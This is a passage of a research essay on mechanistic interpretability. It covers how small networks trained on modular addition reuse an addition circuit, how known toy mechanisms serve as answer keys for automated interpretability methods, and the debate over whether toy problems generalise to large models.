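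The transformer has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a single feed-forward layer of 512 neurons. Exoo and colleagues left about 30% of the 3,481 pairs of numbers out of training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 with c = 1. They also kept certain variables out of certain positions in the training sums. The trained network correctly answered 99.4% of a test set of unseen pairs and 99.6% of a test set with variables in new positions.

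The lookup uses two attention layers. The first copies each variable's name to the assigned number after it, and copies the names in the sum to the last symbol of the prompt. The second copies the numbers with matching variable names to that last symbol. The feed-forward layer then receives almost the same input whether the prompt contained the numbers themselves or variables that stood for them.

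Exoo and colleagues tested this by removing the lookup. They took the embeddings of two numbers, applied the second attention layer's copying map to each, added the results and ran only the feed-forward layer and the unembedding. This fragment got all but two of the 3,481 pairs right (99.94%). They also trained linear read-outs to predict the network's answer. These failed on the state before the feed-forward layer and succeeded on the state after it, as we would expect if the neurons do the multiplying.

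The experiment shows that a network can reuse one addition circuit for inputs that arrive by different routes. The network learned to add plain numbers first, within 5,000 training steps. The lookup appeared suddenly soon afterwards, and the last failures, on sums with b in second place, disappeared by about step 16,000.

This is a mild test of the five conditions because attention handles the whole extra job, so the feed-forward layer still has only one task and all 512 neurons for it. Exoo and colleagues analysed the mechanism in one training run, although a second run had similar accuracy curves. They showed the match with waves for only one neuron, and only before its nonlinear function was applied.

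They compare that neuron with Gromov's construction, which allows separate phases for the two numbers. The fragment they isolated can't have separate phases because it applies the same map to both numbers before adding them. So if its neurons use waves, they must double angles as in the pizza algorithm, with the same weak pairs on each circle. Measuring the output phases would show whether they do.

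### Toy networks as an answer key

A known mechanism is also useful for testing methods meant to find mechanisms automatically. If a method can't find the waves in a network known to contain them, we have little reason to trust it on a language model.

For this purpose, Lin compared the waves with patterns in how a network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The patterns come from the empirical neural tangent kernel, a table that compares these responses for every pair of inputs. Each pattern assigns a number to every input, so it is a candidate feature. Researchers can use this method without any prior idea of what the features might be.

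In Lin's squaring network, where a perfect match would score 28, the strongest group of patterns scored 27.54 for the waves in a, and the next group scored 26.53 for the waves in a + b. Random patterns scored about 1.8. In a transformer with two key frequencies, where the maximum was 4, the matches scored between 3.86 and 3.97. The method also gave a hint about where in the transformer the different waves occur. Patterns for attention and for the feed-forward layer's incoming weights matched sums of waves in a and b, while waves in a + b appeared in patterns for the outgoing weights and the unembedding.

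Some of this success does not depend on training. The squaring network's first group matched the waves before any training, because one-hot inputs have nothing in common unless they share a or b, and this alone gives the kernel a symmetry that produces waves. The match with the waves in a + b is better evidence, because it grew during training, and fastest around the time the network began to generalise. But the same group also contains the waves in a − b, which the network has to cancel, so the method identifies what the neurons produce but not which of it the answer needs.

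Lin then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, using 1,024 short passages from simple stories. The test was whether a pattern could predict grammatical features, such as whether the next word would be a noun or a past-tense verb. On 13 of 14 features, the best pattern did better than the best principal component of the activations. The score is the chance that a passage with the feature ranks above one without it, and it averages 0.89 for the patterns and 0.85 for the principal components. The gain is consistent but small. The test is also weaker than the one on modular addition, because we know that the toy network computes with waves but not whether Gemma computes with categories like nouns. Lin also notes that the evidence is correlational, since no experiment used these patterns to change the model's behaviour.

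The local interaction basis of Bushnaq and colleagues did less well. It discards directions that have no effect on the next layer and rotates the rest so that as few of them as possible interact. In the middle layer of five transformers for p = 113, it kept about 3 irrelevant directions across the five networks, while principal components kept about 14. It separated frequencies better than principal components in only one network. Across attention, it always needed fewer connections than principal components to keep 99.9% accuracy. Across the feed-forward layer, which this kind of test ought to help explain, it needed fewer in only three of the five networks.

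Bushnaq and colleagues found that the four most important directions in GPT2-small tracked a word's position in the text, and that most of the others they examined had no clear meaning. They conclude that the method in its current form is not applicable to large language models. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. This is true of the modular-addition networks, so testing on them could not have shown that the assumption was a problem.

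Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, describe activations with a large dictionary of features and assume that only a few are active at once. Modular addition would be a hard test for them because its waves are active on every input. An autoencoder would probably replace each wave with several features, as may have happened with the last-digit features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Comparing those features with the known waves would show how much of the mechanism the autoencoder's description hides.

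### The dispute over toy problems

Critics within AI safety object that success on toy problems does not carry over. They say the hard part of explaining a network is coming up with a hypothesis about the program it runs, and toy tasks remove that part because a person can easily write the program. They also argue that a problem someone can solve with a few lines of code doesn't need deep learning, so the failures that matter in advanced systems won't resemble these problems. They add that the work takes a lot of expert labour and has produced few tools that engineers would choose over others.

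Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on one task. They say that larger models will probably need automated methods.

The history of modular addition shows that toy networks can be hard to explain, which weakens one part of the criticism. A program for the task fits on one line, but the hypothesis about the neurons was still not easy to find. Critics even granted that the 2023 study left little room for doubt about how its network worked, which now looks too generous. But the same history makes the worry about labour more serious, because several teams spent years on 512 neurons with one task and no superposition.

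Defenders reply that toy problems have often led to useful theories in other sciences, and that a new method is much easier to check when the correct answer is already known. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* calls modular arithmetic "in some sense a toy problem" but argues that studying it can lead to insights about operations with more practical uses.

Neel Nanda, who now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has defended toy problems as good practice and as test beds, but he guessed that none of the Fourier analysis would carry over to other problems. Researchers have since found waves in language models, but mainly where the models handle numbers, months or positions in a text, which largely fits his guess. By July 2025 he had moved away from the hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models.

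I think the case for using toy networks as a source of hypotheses is strongest for closely related tasks. Researchers had seen waves in small networks, so they looked for them in GPT-J and Llama, and found them. Toy networks are also good test beds for exposing a method's flaws, since a method that fails on modular addition has a problem. But a method may succeed there only because the toy network happens to be easy to explain.

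A harder test could reduce that asymmetry. Researchers could train one network to add mod p and to do several hundred unrelated tasks, with too few dimensions to keep them all apart, and then test whether each method recovers the waves. They would be less sure of the correct answer than in a network that only adds, because a network short of dimensions might add in another way. They could check this by giving the same network more dimensions in stages and seeing whether the waves and the doubled phases appear.
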